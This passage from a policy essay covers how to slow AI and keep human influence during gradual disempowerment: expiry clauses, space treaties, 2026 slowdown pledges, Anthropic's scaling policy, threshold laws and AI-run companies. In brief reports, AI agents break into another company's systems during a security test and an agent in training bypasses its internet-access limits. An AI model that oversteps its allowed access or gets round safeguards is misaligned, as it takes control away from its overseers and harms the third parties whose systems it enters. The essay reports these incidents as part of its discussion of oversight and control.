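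Expiry dates could also do harm. Suppose a law requiring human judges lapsed after 19 years unless parliament renewed it. If people had lost influence by then, they might not be able to win the vote. It would be safer to put expiry dates on the powers given to AI, and to keep the laws that protect people's influence in force unless voters change them. A worldwide ban on developing AI should probably expire too, because the world could get stuck with it.

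MacAskill also wants to delay decisions about who owns space. The sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country or company that was briefly ahead could use resources in space to stay ahead permanently. He suggests agreements that would take effect only under certain conditions, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of the Earth's. Countries may be more willing to sign these now, while most experts think rapid expansion into space is decades away and signing seems to require no sacrifice. Most people's worries about AI have little to do with space, but adding a few lines to a treaty would be an easy precaution.

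### Attempts to buy time in 2026

Slowing AI development could give people longer to do all of this. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. They argued that society might need the option of gaining time and that no company or country could easily slow down alone, but they didn't ask for a pause. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

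This request does well on the tests because inspection methods take years to develop and may be useless if they are finished late, and a government that has them can still decide not to slow anything down.

In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and called for companies to slow the improvement of AI models, hoping to give safety work an extra year or two to catch up. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI laboratories had all endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

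Some companies had already stopped parts of their work. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a security test. In September it announced a wider pause after an agent in training bypassed the limits on its internet access. At the end of that month, Donald Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it was voluntary and no court could enforce it.

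The companies have gone further since October. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, set out principles for legislation and described what Anthropic was already doing. The company delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News reports that smaller research projects continued during the delay, that more than 100 employees were moving to safety and security work, and that Amodei promised to extend the delay if security progressed too slowly. OpenAI's leaders responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much more intelligent than people AI should become.

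La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* lists the five principles. Companies would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally. Government agencies or approved auditors could test models and block dangerous ones. Outside evaluators would work inside companies with the same access as employees. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop its successor. Regulators could stop a company from training or releasing a model that had passed certain capability levels without matching safeguards. Anthropic has tried the waiting period itself, but for only 14 days.

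Some critics want much more than a slowdown. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, thinks stopping or pausing AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian countries might then build it first.

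These efforts mainly address dangers other than gradual disempowerment. Amodei's September essay lists loss of control over AI systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption. Of these, only economic disruption is close to gradual disempowerment. A model could pass every safety test in his proposed law, follow its instructions, and still replace the staff of an entire ministry. The waiting period is the most relevant principle because it is meant to keep people involved in developing AI, which is the work Amodei's own company is handing over to AI fastest.

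A slowdown could still help if people used the extra time. In the earlier example, the point of no return is equally likely to come at any time from year 4 to year 14, and a reform takes six years. If AI companies slowed down enough to move that range back by two years, the chance that a reform started now would come too late would fall from 20% to zero. But if legislators waited two years to start the reform, the chance would be 20% again. Moving the range back by six weeks would lower the chance for a reform started now by only about 1 percentage point.

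Slower progress at the leading companies also wouldn't stop everyone else from adopting existing models. Even if nobody trained a better one, companies and ministries could spend the next decade giving more of their work to the models already on sale.

The usual objection to slowing down is that China would take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies couldn't follow American advances so closely. They train on the output of American models, for example, and copy methods that have already worked. If American progress slowed, they would have less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that restricting American companies' computing power or research methods would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

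If so, a US slowdown would survive competition better than many people expect, at least for a while. A longer one would need an agreement. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill thinks the leaders of both countries would have reason to want one, since an economy that doubled every six months could threaten anyone in power. Each country could watch the other and respond if it broke the agreement. Violations would be easier to see if the agreement limited new power stations and chips rather than software. The agreement would work only if neither country could gain a decisive lead before the other noticed.

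### Promising to act when an indicator is crossed

A company or government can promise to act when some measurement reaches a set level, instead of slowing down now. This appeals to people who disagree about the danger. Those who think the level is decades away can accept the promise because it requires no change yet, and those who expect it soon get protection in time.

Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. The company promised to pause if its models became dangerous in certain ways before it had matching safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and under the new version it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

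Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could become less safe. It also said its thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected, because tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed one.

Anthropic's reasoning about competition may well be right, but its rivals were already a problem when it made the promise. A pledge gives the public little protection if the company can rewrite it when keeping it becomes expensive. The six-week delay in November shows that Anthropic will still sometimes slow down voluntarily, but it decides for itself when and for how long.

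A shared threshold might deal with the competition. In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that leading laboratories agree not to develop models beyond a set level of "perplexity", a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, until they could monitor the models' behaviour well enough. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI's scores fell from 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its latest models. Lower scores mean better predictions, but perplexity in its usual form can't fall below 1, so these figures must use a different scale. The laboratories have no binding agreement, and the proposal doesn't specify a first threshold.

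Pachocki accepts that a model can become more capable without its score changing, for example through better reasoning techniques. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still build a more dangerous model. The score would also be useless as a warning that humans were losing influence, since a government could hand all its work to a model whose score stayed the same.

Putting the promise into law would stop companies from rewriting it, but a legislature could still change the law. In 1985, the US Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which required automatic spending cuts if the deficit exceeded yearly targets. Congress relaxed the targets in 1987 and replaced the system in 1990, when it would have required enormous cuts. By contrast, US Social Security payments have risen automatically with prices since 1975. Millions of people benefit from the increases and could vote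 against any politician who tried to stop them.

This suggests using small automatic steps that benefit many voters. For example, a law could add 1 percentage point to a tax on AI for every point that labour's share of national income fell below 55%, and pay the money to citizens. If something other than AI had caused the fall, a rise of 1 point would do limited harm. If the law instead banned all new AI models once the share reached 50%, the whole economy would depend on one disputed statistic, and companies would contest even tiny changes in it. But even a well-designed law would last only if voters could still punish politicians for repealing it.

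### How early action can go wrong

Early measures can also speed up the loss they are meant to prevent. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a new kind of company that AI systems would run and people would own. Each company would appear in a public registry, and an AI agent would need the company's digital certificate to sign a contract or spend company money. If an agent caused harm, a court could trace its actions to a human owner and make the company pay.

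One worry is that such companies would accumulate wealth and make gradual disempowerment worse. Arbel and colleagues reply that the profits of automation have to go somewhere, that governments could tax these companies and distribute the money, and that people could still vote to keep AI out of critical industries. But they assume that votes would still affect policy after AI-run companies controlled much of the economy, which is the point in doubt.

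Arbel and colleagues want governments to act while AI agents are still limited. Their proposed registry, which would connect AI agents to their owners, deserves this urgency. It would help courts now, and a government could abolish it if it failed. Letting AI-run companies hold property and make contracts is riskier, because millions of customers, lenders and pension funds might soon depend on those companies. A government could set up the registry first and postpone the rest.

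A right of appeal can make people accept a system that they would otherwise oppose. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, used a simple program rather than AI to calculate welfare debts from averaged income figures, and it wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people. In 2017, an appeals tribunal found in several cases that the debts had no legal basis. The government accepted those rulings but left the scheme unchanged and kept it running for more than two years. People could win their own appeals without having any influence over the system. Appeals would protect people better if a ministry had to suspend the system when, say, a tenth of them succeeded, and could not restart it until it had found the fault.

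Rules that require a person to be present can outlive their purpose too. From 1937, an agreement with the unions kept firemen on many American diesel locomotives, although their main job had been to tend the fire in steam engines. In 1963, arbitrators decided that the railways didn't need about 90% of the firemen on freight trains and in rail yards. A law requiring a doctor to sign every AI diagnosis could end up the same way, with doctors signing hundreds of forms a day without reading them. The law would then protect their jobs for a while, at the patients' expense, without giving anyone more influence over the diagnosis. A regulator could test whether doctors were really checking the diagnoses by slipping known errors into the cases and counting how many they caught.
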